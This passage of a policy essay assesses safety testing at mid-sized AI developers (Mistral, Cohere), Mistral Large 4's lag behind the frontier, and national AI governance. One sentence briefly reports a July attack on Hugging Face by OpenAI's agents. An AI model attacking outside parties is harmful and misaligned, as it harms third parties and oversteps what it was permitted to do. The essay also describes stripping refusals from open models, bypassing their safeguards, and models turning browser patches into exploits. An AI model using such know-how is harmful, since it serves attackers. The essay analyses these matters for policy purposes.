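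Large 4 came out more than a year after those three models and may well match them on some of the biological tests. If it does, adopting the template would have required Mistral to keep its best model closed or show with stronger evidence, such as a laboratory trial, that the model was safe. Because open weights are central to what Mistral sells, a set of tests costing a few hundred thousand dollars could put a large part of its business at risk.

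This cost is different from being unable to pay for the tests. Government money for testing would not remove it, and might even make Mistral more reluctant to test. Cohere has less at stake, since it earns money mainly from private deployments and could keep a model's weights under contract.

### Comparisons between companies

If money were the main obstacle, richer companies should do more. In the AI Safety Index they mostly do. All five American-owned companies had published tests of dangerous capabilities, while Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not. But American expectations about disclosure could produce the same pattern, and so could the greater danger of stronger models, since most of the five build more capable models than Mistral does. Alibaba Cloud is an exception to the pattern, as it belongs to one of China's largest companies but had published no such tests.

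Money is not enough for good safety practices. xAI has far more than Mistral and still received a failing grade, partly because the institute's experts saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Its bounty programme pays up to $20,000 for conventional security flaws but excludes model behaviour. However, xAI had tested Grok 4.1 for biological, chemical and cyber skills, partly with public question sets.

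Published frameworks are a better test of whether small developers can take part. Cohere, which earns less than Mistral, and Magic, which is only an American start-up, both published frameworks after the Seoul summit, so Mistral could have afforded to write one. Naver and G42 are weaker evidence, since Naver is a large internet company and G42 had expert help and invests heavily in computing. This doesn't prove that Mistral could afford everything in Anthropic's framework, because Cohere kept its own cheap by leaving out thresholds for catastrophic risks.

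The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire took even less work to complete. The institute sent its 35 questions on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. At an hour per question, one employee could have answered them within a working week. Z.ai replied even though it had to admit that it had no published framework and had commissioned no outside tests. Of the four companies that did not reply, at least two had plenty of staff. Mistral almost certainly chose not to reply, though not necessarily because it opposed safety work. It considers the institute's method unfair to open models, and a company's lawyers may worry that regulators will use the answers against the company.

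Some developers already pay for tests that could inform a risk assessment. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a public test of finding flaws in real software, but it presented the score as an achievement, and the institute did not count it as risk assessment. Mistral promoted Large 4's score on a related test in much the same way. Deciding in advance which score would delay a release takes some expert judgement but very little money.

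Mistral's behaviour after its latest funding round is harder to interpret. It raised €3 billion in September and let outsiders examine Large 4's cyber skills in October. It planned to release the weights three weeks after the preview, which gave outside testers about as much time as OpenAI's longest continuous pre-release access, between two and three weeks. The new money may have made this testing possible, but Large 4's unusually high hacking score also gave Mistral a new reason for caution. Its next large model will be more informative, because if a lack of money held back biological testing, Mistral will probably start it now.

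### Customers and beliefs

Differences between customers may explain part of the gap. In its framework, Cohere calls itself a "security-first enterprise AI company" and addresses businesses that build on its products. Such customers care more about leaked records than about virology, which would explain why Cohere describes access controls in detail and why Mistral built a filter. But customer differences can't explain the whole gap, because Anthropic also sells heavily to businesses and tests its models for biological weapons risks.

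Beliefs about risk may also contribute to the gap. A company that expects a test to find nothing will consider it a waste of money, and Cohere's founders and Mistral's leadership are both sceptical about the most serious dangers. But leaders' statements about risk are a poor guide to what their companies do. Elon Musk supported Amodei's call to slow down, yet his own company failed the index.

The more a company would lose from a bad test result, the more tempting it is to believe the test is unnecessary. The Future of Life Institute points out that developers design their own tests and decide what to disclose, which rewards them for making the tests lenient. This applies to the leading laboratories too, but a company that publishes no results leaves outsiders with even less to check.

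### Security incidents

Security is a useful test of means because customers demand it, and a breach at a company that sells secure AI is unlikely to result from indifference. Mistral's code was stolen after an attack in May 2026, in which a hacking group called TeamPCP inserted malicious code into TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, TanStack has more than 177 million weekly downloads, and the malicious code stole passwords and access keys from developers.

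Mistral (2026) found that the attack involved one developer's device. A self-spreading program used the device to publish altered versions of the packages that customers use to connect their software to Mistral's models. Nine versions, for JavaScript, did not work because they relied on a missing file. The tenth, for Python, was online for about three hours and collected login details from Linux machines as soon as a program loaded it. Mistral ended its investigation on 14 May and reported no effect on its global infrastructure.

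TechRadar reports that the hackers also got into a system Mistral uses to manage its code. An account using the TeamPCP name then offered about 5 gigabytes of internal files for sale. Nobody had publicly confirmed that the files were genuine when Hackread published *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*.

Mistral's limited means probably don't explain why the attackers got in. The campaign also reached GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store much of the world's code. An employee there had installed a malicious extension that was available for only 18 minutes, according to Notebookcheck. If GitHub could not keep the attackers out, a larger security budget might not have protected Mistral.

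Cohere's known problems are software flaws rather than confirmed break-ins. CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) concerns a Cohere tool that runs AI-written code in isolation. An attacker who can run any code there may be able to break that isolation. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61162 Cohere North AI* (2026) describes faulty access controls in North, Cohere's platform for AI agents, that let an attacker overwrite users' information, and rates the flaw as high severity. Large software companies have such flaws too, and the number published partly depends on how hard people have looked for them.

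Both companies disclose security problems that customers need to fix. Mistral's *Security advisories* lists two for 2026, the May attack and a March problem with how its AI Studio handled files. Mistral can therefore investigate a fault and publish its findings within days. It has not published reports on dangerous capabilities, which again suggests that what it discloses depends more on customer demand than on the resources needed to write a report.

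### Sharing the work

Companies can share several of the fixed costs. METR put its template in the public domain, so anyone may copy and change it. The November 2025 version follows the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and draws on California's law. It supplies wording for the whole process, from choosing risks to reporting incidents. A developer still has to fill in its own forecasts and justify its own limits, and METR does not consider the template state of the art.

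The template would give Mistral or Cohere a measurable limit, which neither has published. A model reaches the template's cyber tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that take a typical human expert eight hours. Cohere wrote its framework before this template existed. G42, which had help from SaferAI, is the clearest example of a mid-sized developer that used outside expertise.

Public test sets also save money. METR lists free ones for hacking, virology, laboratory work and AI research, but warns that scores do not translate clearly into real harm. These tests may be more useful to trailing developers than to the leaders. Opus 4.7 solves 96 percent of the Cybench hacking challenges on the first attempt, so developers can no longer learn much about it from that test. If a weaker model fails most of them, its developer can take some reassurance, provided the testers tried hard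 to bring out the model's abilities. If it does well, the developer needs harder and more expensive tests.

Developers would save the most by sharing trials with human participants. If four developers each ran a trial comparing 50 people who use a model with 50 who have only the internet, they would need 400 participants. With one shared control group, they would need 250, and they would rent one laboratory instead of four. The leaders already share some of this cost through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinated and partly paid for the Panoplia trial. Even Anthropic ran no such trials for Opus 4.7, after running two smaller ones for Opus 4.6, so money or time seems to limit this kind of test everywhere.

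Government institutes can do some of the outside testing. The British and American institutes tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, which gives testers free use of its models but reports no financial ties to either institute. A small developer would mainly have to provide access and staff time. Mistral has had some help of this kind, since state authorities took part in the cyber tests of Large 4. An institute can also test an open-weight model without the developer's help, but only after release.

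Outside auditors could check what a company does internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving them secure access to non-public information so they can examine a developer's systems and verify its safety claims. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes the narrower step of checking whether a company follows its own framework. Both proposals are aimed at frontier companies, and a compliance review would achieve little at the two main mid-sized developers. Mistral has no public framework for a reviewer to check. Cohere's framework does not require testing whether its models help with biological weapons, so the company could pass a review without anyone learning whether they do.

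Auditors also have to stay independent of the companies that pay them. Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer pay its auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. An auditor could still be lenient with a client to win next year's contract. If several mid-sized developers paid into a common fund that chose the auditor, auditors would have less reason to be lenient, and the developers could share the cost of training auditors and preparing tests.

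## Whether trailing the frontier lowers the risk

METR's template and the EU's Code of Practice both relax security duties for a model that is weaker than one anyone can already download, on the assumption that such a model adds little danger. This assumption is only partly true for Mistral. Its best model is probably six to fifteen months behind the leading laboratories' models, and fifteen months ago those laboratories had already started adding special safeguards against biological misuse.

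### How many months behind

The capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a given level and a trailing developer's model reaching it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) is useful for measuring it because it combines many benchmarks into one score and covers models of different ages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a rough conversion is

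lag in months = 12 × (leader's score − trailing model's score) / 14.

Mistral's Medium 3, released in May 2025, scores 135.4 in a table from Epoch AI. The leader at the time, OpenAI's o3, scores 147.1, so the formula gives a lag of ten months. The lag is eight months if measured from the release of the first leading model to score as high as Medium 3, OpenAI's o1-mini. The uncertainty is large, because Epoch's interval for Medium 3 runs from 126 to 140. At the top of that range the lag would be about six months, and at the bottom Medium 3 would match the original GPT-4, from March 2023. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* gives a score of 133, which would add two months.

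Epoch's tables predate Mistral's Large 4, so the model's lag behind the frontier has to be estimated indirectly. Several Chinese open-weight models beat it on general tests. Epoch found that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. If that gap has held, Large 4 is more than four months behind, and six months is a reasonable lower limit.

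The upper limit for the lag is about 15 months. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53, while the preview of Large 4 scored 38 on nearly the same version of the index. Fable 5.1 scored three points higher than Fable 5, which came out about three months earlier, and at that rate a 15-point gap represents 15 months of progress. One company's progress over one summer is thin evidence, so the best guess is between the lower and upper limits, at about ten months.

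The four-month figure mostly describes Chinese models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, so it should not be applied to Mistral. Converting points to months is also imprecise, since the formula would turn Epoch's average gap of 8 points into seven months rather than four. All these lags compare released models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they use only internally.

Cohere's lag on general tests is longer, since the preview of Large 4 scored above all of Cohere's models, and it is probably more than a year. But Cohere builds small models for particular jobs, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can get a low ECI score while being very capable in their own field.

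### The matched-model test

A model's lag behind the frontier is more useful for judging its danger when the model is compared with a particular leading model. An assessor can find the leading model it roughly matches, then check whether that leading model's developer thought it needed stronger safeguards. If so, being behind the frontier is no longer a good reason for the trailing developer to go without them.

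Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs extra safeguards. The company first applied that level to biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT Agent, and to cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in late October 2026, about fifteen months after ChatGPT Agent and nearly nine months after GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Assumed lag of Large 4 | OpenAI model from that time | Extra safeguards for biology by then? | For cybersecurity? |
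|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| 10 months | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Yes | No |
| 15 months | ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | Yes, just introduced | No |

The test supports stronger safeguards for biology at every lag in the range. For cybersecurity, the answer depends on the lag, so settling it requires direct evidence about hacking skills.

Medium 3 would have been cleared by the same test in May 2025, because it matched models from September 2024 and OpenAI had not yet rated any model High. Mistral may be no further behind now than it was then, but the frontier has since passed the level at which the leading developers became worried, and a developer that stays ten months behind will reach each dangerous level ten months after they do.

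OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. The test therefore shows when a leading laboratory stopped being confident that its models were safe without extra protection, which may be well before they became dangerous. The test raises less concern about Cohere, because a model more than fifteen months behind would match the leading models from before July 2025, although Anthropic had similar worries about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

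### Why an overall score can mislead

Claude Opus 4 scores 143 on the ECI, less than o3, which OpenAI had released a month earlier without a High rating for biology. Yet Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give serious help with a weapon. Greater caution at Anthropic may partly explain the difference, but this result would be impossible if overall scores decided which models need safeguards.

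An average lag can also hide one strong skill. Suppose a model is 14 months behind the frontier on eight skills and 2 months behind on a ninth, finding security flaws. Its average lag is 12.7 months, and anyone looking only at that figure would think defenders had a year to prepare when they had two months.

Large 4 may have such a profile. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the finished version scores 79 percent on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and repair real memory faults in open-source software. Artificial Analysis includes this test in its broader Cyber Index, and Mistral published the scores of several open models on it.

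| Open-weight model | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 76% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 56% | 79% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (Z.ai) | 50% | 74% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 36% | 29% |

GLM-5.3 beats Large 4 on general tests, but Large 4 scores far higher here. This doesn't prove that Large 4 is better at cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranks GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on Epoch's own cyber scale, 6–7 months behind the closed frontier. The full GLM-5.3 also scored less than half as high as its lighter Flash version, which is unlikely to reflect a real difference in skill, so refusals or the test setup probably lowered its score. If Large 4 is about as good as GLM-5.3 at cyber tasks, it matches leading models from March or April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced its extra cyber safeguards.

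How far a model trails the frontier can vary even within a single skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, the best open model for cyber tasks in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. In long exercises on simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which is three months older than Opus 4.6.

An overall score can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Large 4 is weakest in science, so it may be less useful for biology than its overall score suggests. But the science tests in that index cover physics and research work in a terminal, not virology, so they can't replace a biological evaluation.

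### What a trailing open model adds

Attackers care about the best model they can use freely, which may be well below the frontier. If a stronger open model is already available, a new weaker one gives them little. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro both score above Mistral's Large 4 on the Cyber Index, so the release of Large 4's weights gave a capable criminal group almost no additional hacking ability.

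If the stronger models are closed, a weaker open model can be more useful to an attacker. Suppose a leading closed model can do 80 percent of the harmful tasks an attacker wants, but its safeguards block 95 percent of those. The attacker completes 4 percent of the tasks. With a trailing open model that can do 40 percent and has had its refusals removed, the attacker completes all 40 percent, ten times as many. This is roughly the situation in any field where Large 4 is the strongest open model. Nobody outside Mistral can say whether it is the strongest in biology, because no test results are public.

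Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, slightly more than the preview and far more than the 51 percent it measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, these figures come from Mistral's own tests, and AISI found that the safeguards of open models are easy to bypass, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

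The argument that others have already released something stronger is also weak because several developers can use it at once. If four companies publish models of similar strength, each can truthfully say that withholding its own would change little, but attackers would lose a lot if all four held back. Mistral's argument works only as long as Chinese developers keep publishing models at least as strong. While they do, a European rule that bound only Mistral would achieve little in cybersecurity. It would achieve more if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

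A lag also gives defenders warning, because when a closed model shows a new hacking skill, they have until an open model catches up to repair their systems. AISI puts this period at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, agrees that GLM-5.2 probably led the open models in cyber skills when it came out and was still well below the strongest closed American models.

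How much the warning helps depends on how quickly defenders can act. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch researchers gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for six Firefox releases, and it turned them into working attacks, each triggered by a single click, for roughly $1,000 apiece. A model half a year behind the frontier could do this even against browser makers, who are among the fastest defenders. SaferAI is pessimistic for similar reasons. Its researcher Papadatos told The Next Web, in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. In biology, half a year gives defenders very little time, since new vaccines and stricter controls on DNA orders can take years.

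Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack by OpenAI's agents, and some of Mistral's customers use Large 4 to probe their own software for weaknesses. Mistral's nationality matters because a European ministry may refuse to run a Chinese model, while a criminal will use whichever model works best. So Large 4 may add more to defence than to attack in cybersecurity. No comparable benefit is likely to offset the harm if a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

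### Mensch's claims of parity

Arthur Mensch has sometimes described Mistral as closer to the frontier than these estimates suggest. According to The Decoder, he told a French commission of inquiry that Mistral's models or Chinese ones could find the same vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos. He was arguing that the French army should not let Mythos scan its code, because the resulting dependence would be nearly impossible to reverse.

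If he meant that these models were as good as Mythos at finding flaws, the evidence from mid-2026 is against him. AISI counted April's Mythos preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and the best open model it tested in June only matched Claude models from before that jump. The claim has since become more plausible for Chinese models, because GLM-5.3 in October performed at the level closed frontier models had reached in March or April. For Mistral, the CyberGym score is encouraging but not conclusive, because the American models refused some of the tasks, which makes the comparison unfair.

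A weaker version of the claim is easier to accept. Finding a flaw is much easier once someone has shown where to look. Suppose a program has 10,000 files, one of which contains a flaw. A model notices the flaw 80 percent of the time when it reads that file, but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the others. It will probably succeed if it is given the right file, but if it has to search the whole program, it will also raise about 100 false alarms that someone has to check. Two models may both be able to "find the same vulnerability", but the one that raises fewer false alarms is far more useful to an army or an attacker.

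Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of what it could do. If Mistral's models can do the same, as Mensch claims, the case for restricting them is just as strong, yet Mistral publishes its best models for anyone to download. The company can't consistently say both that its models match Mythos and that they are too far behind to need such precautions.

In September 2026 Mensch said that the American laboratories' lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next-generation model would close the gap "very significantly", according to Constantin. Ten months is a short time, but a lag of that length corresponds to nearly 12 ECI points, about one and a half times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mistral released Large 4 a week after the interview. If that was the model he meant, his forecast was fair, since it closed about 40 percent of the distance between Mistral's previous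 flagship and the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

### If the leaders stopped

If the leading laboratories slowed down, mid-sized developers would lag less far behind. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They noted that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone. One reason is that competitors who are behind would catch up.

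If the leaders stopped improving their models for 12 months, a developer 6 months behind would catch up after 6 months at its normal pace, or after the full 12 at half that pace. The table extends this example to the estimates for Large 4.

| Lag at the start | Follower keeps its pace | Follower works at half its pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Catches up after 6 months | Catches up after 12 months |
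| 10 months | Catches up after 10 months | Still 4 months behind at the end |
| 15 months | Still 3 months behind at the end | Still 9 months behind at the end |

Mistral might not be able to keep up its pace, because larger models need more computing power. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips, according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). If these were as fast as the chips it used for Large 3, they would take more than 16 months to perform the 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch tentatively estimates were used to train GPT-5, and about ten years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch estimates for xAI's Grok 4. Chips twice as fast would halve these times. Mistral is raising money for more computing power, but data centres take time to build.

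However, followers can manage with less compute than the leaders used. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on the ECI, almost as high as GPT-5, which was released five months earlier, and Epoch estimates that it took less than a tenth as much compute to train. One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Mistral says it trained Large 4 from scratch. Training from scratch rules out starting from another company's weights, but the training data could still have included other models' answers.

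A follower that learns from the leaders would slow down as it approached them, because it would have less left to learn. Suppose it makes a share *a* of its normal progress through its own research, and the rest comes from the leaders' models in proportion to the remaining gap. If the leaders stop, a follower that starts L months behind needs

months to catch up = L × ln(1/a) / (1 − a),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a lag of 6 months, a follower that makes 40 percent of its progress itself catches up after about 9 months instead of 6, and one that makes 20 percent itself needs 12. From a lag of 10 months, a follower has to make about 70 percent of its progress itself to catch up within the year.

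A pause limited to American companies would probably fail because of China before Mistral became a problem. The best Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than Mistral, so they would catch up first, and Mistral could then learn from the models they published. If China joined the pause, leaving Mistral out for the first few months would carry little risk, provided the agreement bound any developer whose models caught up with the leaders'.

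## Whether a national developer helps its government govern AI

A pause agreement would bind Mistral only if France or the EU enforced it, and Cohere only if Canada did. A government that hosts such a developer therefore has a power over the company that it lacks over OpenAI or DeepSeek. But it may be reluctant to use that power, because it often funds the developer, buys its products and promotes it abroad. So far there is more evidence of governments protecting their developers than of them using this power.

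### What a home government gains

The clearest benefit of a national developer is that its government has more legal power over it. With a suitable law, a government can require a company on its territory to hand over test results, admit inspectors or obtain a licence before each release. The government can fine a foreign company or bar it from the domestic market, but can't easily send inspectors into its offices. This matters most for open weights, because French inspectors could stop Mistral from publishing a dangerous model but could not stop a foreign developer.

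Officials can also learn from a company they know well. For example, state authorities tested the cyber capabilities of Large 4 before Mistral released its weights. But a government can do such testing without a national developer, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done with OpenAI's models by agreement.

A national developer may also help its government be taken seriously in international talks. Chatham House, a British policy institute, reports that critics accuse European policymakers of over-regulating AI without having "skin in the game", partly because Europe has few frontier companies. A government can answer that criticism if a rule would burden its own country's developer.

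The last advantage of a domestic model is that it helps a country refuse foreign terms. Suppose a country would gain 100 units of benefit from an American model and 60 from a domestic one. It should reject any American terms that do it more than 40 units of harm, whereas without a domestic model it would have to accept terms that do up to 100. These terms can extend well beyond AI. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie scholar, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States had brought food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain. A free Chinese model worth 70 units would strengthen the country's bargaining position more than the domestic one, so the domestic model helps mainly where a ministry or company will not use Chinese models.

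Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat this independence as a matter of degree. In their model, a government divides its budget among data, computing power, models and local norms, and also chooses how open to be to foreign technology, from 0 (isolation) to 1. Openness brings benefits that grow more slowly as it increases, while its risks grow steadily. The best level works out as

openness = (1 − α) × g / r − 1 / k,

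where α is the weight the government puts on control, g the size of the benefits, k how quickly they arrive, and r the cost of exposure. With g = 1, k = 4 and r = 0.8, a government with α = 0.5 should choose an openness of about 0.38, and one with α = 0.6 should choose 0.25. It should choose complete isolation only if α reaches 0.8. But nothing in the model measures whether the country's AI is safe. The "norms" in it are local languages, values and cultural priorities, so a government could score highly on sovereignty without inspecting a single model.

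### What the state takes on

If Canada invests the full C$1.6 billion in Cohere, and a safety order then delays a model and cuts the company's value by a tenth, the government will lose C$160 million on paper. Germany's symbolic stake costs almost nothing, but strict regulation could make it harder for Cohere to keep the guarantees it gave in return. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in Mistral.

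A government that buys from the developer has a further reason for leniency, because withdrawing a model would disrupt its own offices. Ministers who have presented a company as proof of national success will also be reluctant to announce that it failed a safety test. Officials can honestly believe that the company deserves more time, so leniency does not require corruption.

Separating the roles of owner and regulator would help. A state holding company can own the shares while an independent regulator supervises the developer, and the owner can make safety tests a milestone for further payments. The EU's AI Act puts some distance between Mistral and the French government because the AI Office in Brussels enforces it. But the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also backs one of the lead investors in Mistral's September round.

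### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

The most detailed comparison of what such governments do about AI comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the EU up to 30 July 2026, and found 101 documents that deal with general-purpose AI or its particular dangers. From these they extracted the provisions in four areas:

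- assessing large-scale risks
- evaluating models and checking claims about them
- prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities and detecting violations
- reporting serious incidents

If a completed search found nothing in one of these areas, the researchers recorded the absence as a finding. An AI model proposed entries for about four-fifths of the records. The researchers checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every country. The study leaves out defence and national security, where many rules are secret.

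Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while about half of the jurisdictions have none of their own. Many binding provisions have little to do with developers. All twelve of Britain's come from laws on online safety and crime, and none applies to providers of general-purpose models.

Provisions on evaluation have even less legal force. The study found 136 such provisions, of which six are binding. Two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. The paper's abstract contradicts this count by stating that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Either way, Canadian law does not require Cohere to evaluate its models.

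Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only one of these, the EU's AI Office, can order developers to act on its findings.

Schwab and colleagues limit their sample to jurisdictions without a frontier developer, which they define as a company that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. They call France and Canada boundary cases. Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put them below that threshold. Under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, France would probably have dropped out of the sample, because Epoch AI estimates that Mistral used twice that much compute to train Large 2.

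The definition is meant to show whether a government can regulate a model when its abilities are set. Schwab and colleagues write that all twenty countries must govern models built elsewhere, by companies they cannot license or tax. This is true of the most capable models for both France and Canada, but not of Mistral's models in France or Cohere's in Canada.

### Whether to govern development or use

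Leicht argued in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) that middle powers can't constrain frontier development and should stop trying. He expects American developers to enlist their government against any EU rule that became a real burden, and European governments have to fear retaliation. The UN has no power over a major state that objects. Laws with effects abroad work best when they get little attention from politicians, as the EU's data protection rules did, and AI now gets too much.

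He also thinks the attempt does harm, because asking a country to use its limited leverage for a global good makes safety advocates look indifferent to the national interest. He would rather they help governments defend against misuse, protect people from economic losses and prevent AI from setting off conflicts. Leicht and Ball (2026) add in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

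Schwab and colleagues answer that these countries have already made most of the change Leicht wants. Their rules mainly concern public purchasing, platforms, banks and other users of AI. Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 90 apply to a use of AI and 24 to what a system can do. Schwab and colleagues consider this a distinct approach rather than a failed attempt to govern models. They think each country could give its evaluation body the power to act on test results without waiting for an international agreement.

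This answer corrects Leicht's picture of what governments are doing, but it does not refute his claim that they cannot control frontier developers. It also does not show that governments regulate the use of AI well, since most of these provisions are not binding either. Leicht separately warns that procurement rules favouring domestic suppliers are a first step towards protectionism. Schwab and colleagues found no such rule, but they looked only at provisions about risk, so their study would not cover an investment in Cohere.

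Leicht's argument is also about companies in the United States and China. France doesn't need leverage over Washington to inspect Mistral, and testing an open model before release can prevent harm that rules about its use could not. But inspecting Mistral does not reduce the risks from a more capable American model.

A government could avoid this limit by having a national developer at the frontier. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht estimated that this would cost several middle powers together about $500 billion over four years, well over a hundred times what Mistral raised in September. He prefers a trade in which a country quickly builds data centres for an American laboratory and receives the same commercial access to its models as American customers. This trade would not give the country any say in how the laboratory trains or tests its models.

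He is sceptical of a cheaper plan to stay a few months behind the frontier and publish open models. That would give the United States only those months to prepare its defences, and its companies only those months to sell their models, before everyone had a similar one. If he is right, American opposition to a company like Mistral will grow as the company catches up.

### Do countries with developers regulate more?

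If having a developer helped governments govern AI, the countries that host one should have stronger rules. The table uses Schwab and colleagues' findings for the seven countries in their study that host the mid-sized developers discussed earlier. It leaves out EU law, which also applies in France and Germany.

| Country | Developers | Binding provisions of its own | Evaluation body | Duty to report serious incidents |
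|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral | None | Yes | None |
| Germany | Aleph Alpha | None | Yes | None |
| Canada | Cohere | A few | Yes | None |
| South Korea | Naver, LG AI Research | 8 | Yes | Voluntary, for financial companies |
| Japan | Sakana AI | None | Yes | Guideline for public bodies and their suppliers |
| Israel | AI21 Labs | None | None found | Guidance, mainly for financial bodies |
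| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | 2, in a Dubai financial zone | None found | None |

South Korea is the only one of the seven that has imposed binding duties on model developers through its own legislation. None of the other twelve countries in the study has done so, but a difference of one country is small. The most demanding proposals come from Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, whose bills would require developers to assess risks and evaluate models. Schwab and colleagues say ambition might fall as a country's AI industry grows, but that their data cannot settle the question. None of the four bills had passed, and proposing a strict bill commits a government to little.

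The comparison is also unfair to France and Germany, which have less need for national rules because the EU makes rules that apply to them. Their positions in the EU's negotiations are better evidence.

### The AI Act talks of 2023

In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would publish a description of each model and follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Chatham House concludes that France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for these models. The final Act still imposes binding duties on the developers.

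That month Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should regulate products built on AI models rather than the models themselves. Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022 and was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, also campaigned against strict rules for developers.

It is well documented that Mistral and the French government wanted similar things and that the company had access to people in power, but it is an inference that Mistral caused the government's position. President Macron gave that inference some support after the December deal, when he complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced. However, Italy signed the same paper though it had no developer comparable to Mistral, so a government could reach this position for other reasons, such as a general dislike of regulation. Drafts that changed after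 meetings with the company, or testimony from officials, would be stronger evidence of its influence.

Even without proof of influence, the episode counts against the idea that a national developer makes its government a better regulator. France had a promising company at home and argued in the negotiations for lighter duties. The argument from independence also looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament complained that they had been urged to protect European companies, and that one of those companies had then partnered with an American giant.

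### The call for delay in 2025

In July 2025, Mensch and the heads of more than forty other European companies asked the Commission to suspend major duties under the AI Act for two years, including those for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the duties for these models took effect in August as planned. Mistral still signed the Code of Practice that summer.

The EU later postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The letter may have contributed, but nobody can say how much. Chatham House attributes the EU's retreat from strict regulation to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth. It also reports that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over half as much again as four years earlier. A company of Mistral's size cannot account for much of that, but it may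 be more persuasive than its spending suggests because it can present lighter rules as help for Europe rather than for Silicon Valley.

### Canada and Cohere

Canada supported Cohere long before agreeing to buy shares in it. In December 2024 the government promised the company up to C$240 million for computing power, and in August 2025 the two signed an agreement to explore using Cohere's technology in the public service.

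Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, when the government suspended Parliament during a political crisis unrelated to AI. In June, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would stop "over-indexing" on warnings and regulation. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues did not expect a general AI law, saying that the government prioritises commercialisation. Cohere has signed Canada's voluntary code, but the expert said the code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

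The evidence suggests that economic policy has shaped Canada's approach to regulation, but it does not show that Cohere asked for this or that the government was protecting the company. The government agreed to the share purchase more than a year after the bill lapsed, so the purchase cannot explain the absence of a law. Whether Canada will regulate effectively as a shareholder depends partly on the milestones attached to its payments. If they cover only jobs and computing capacity, Canada will have missed an easy way to require safety tests.

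### Defence and public purchasing

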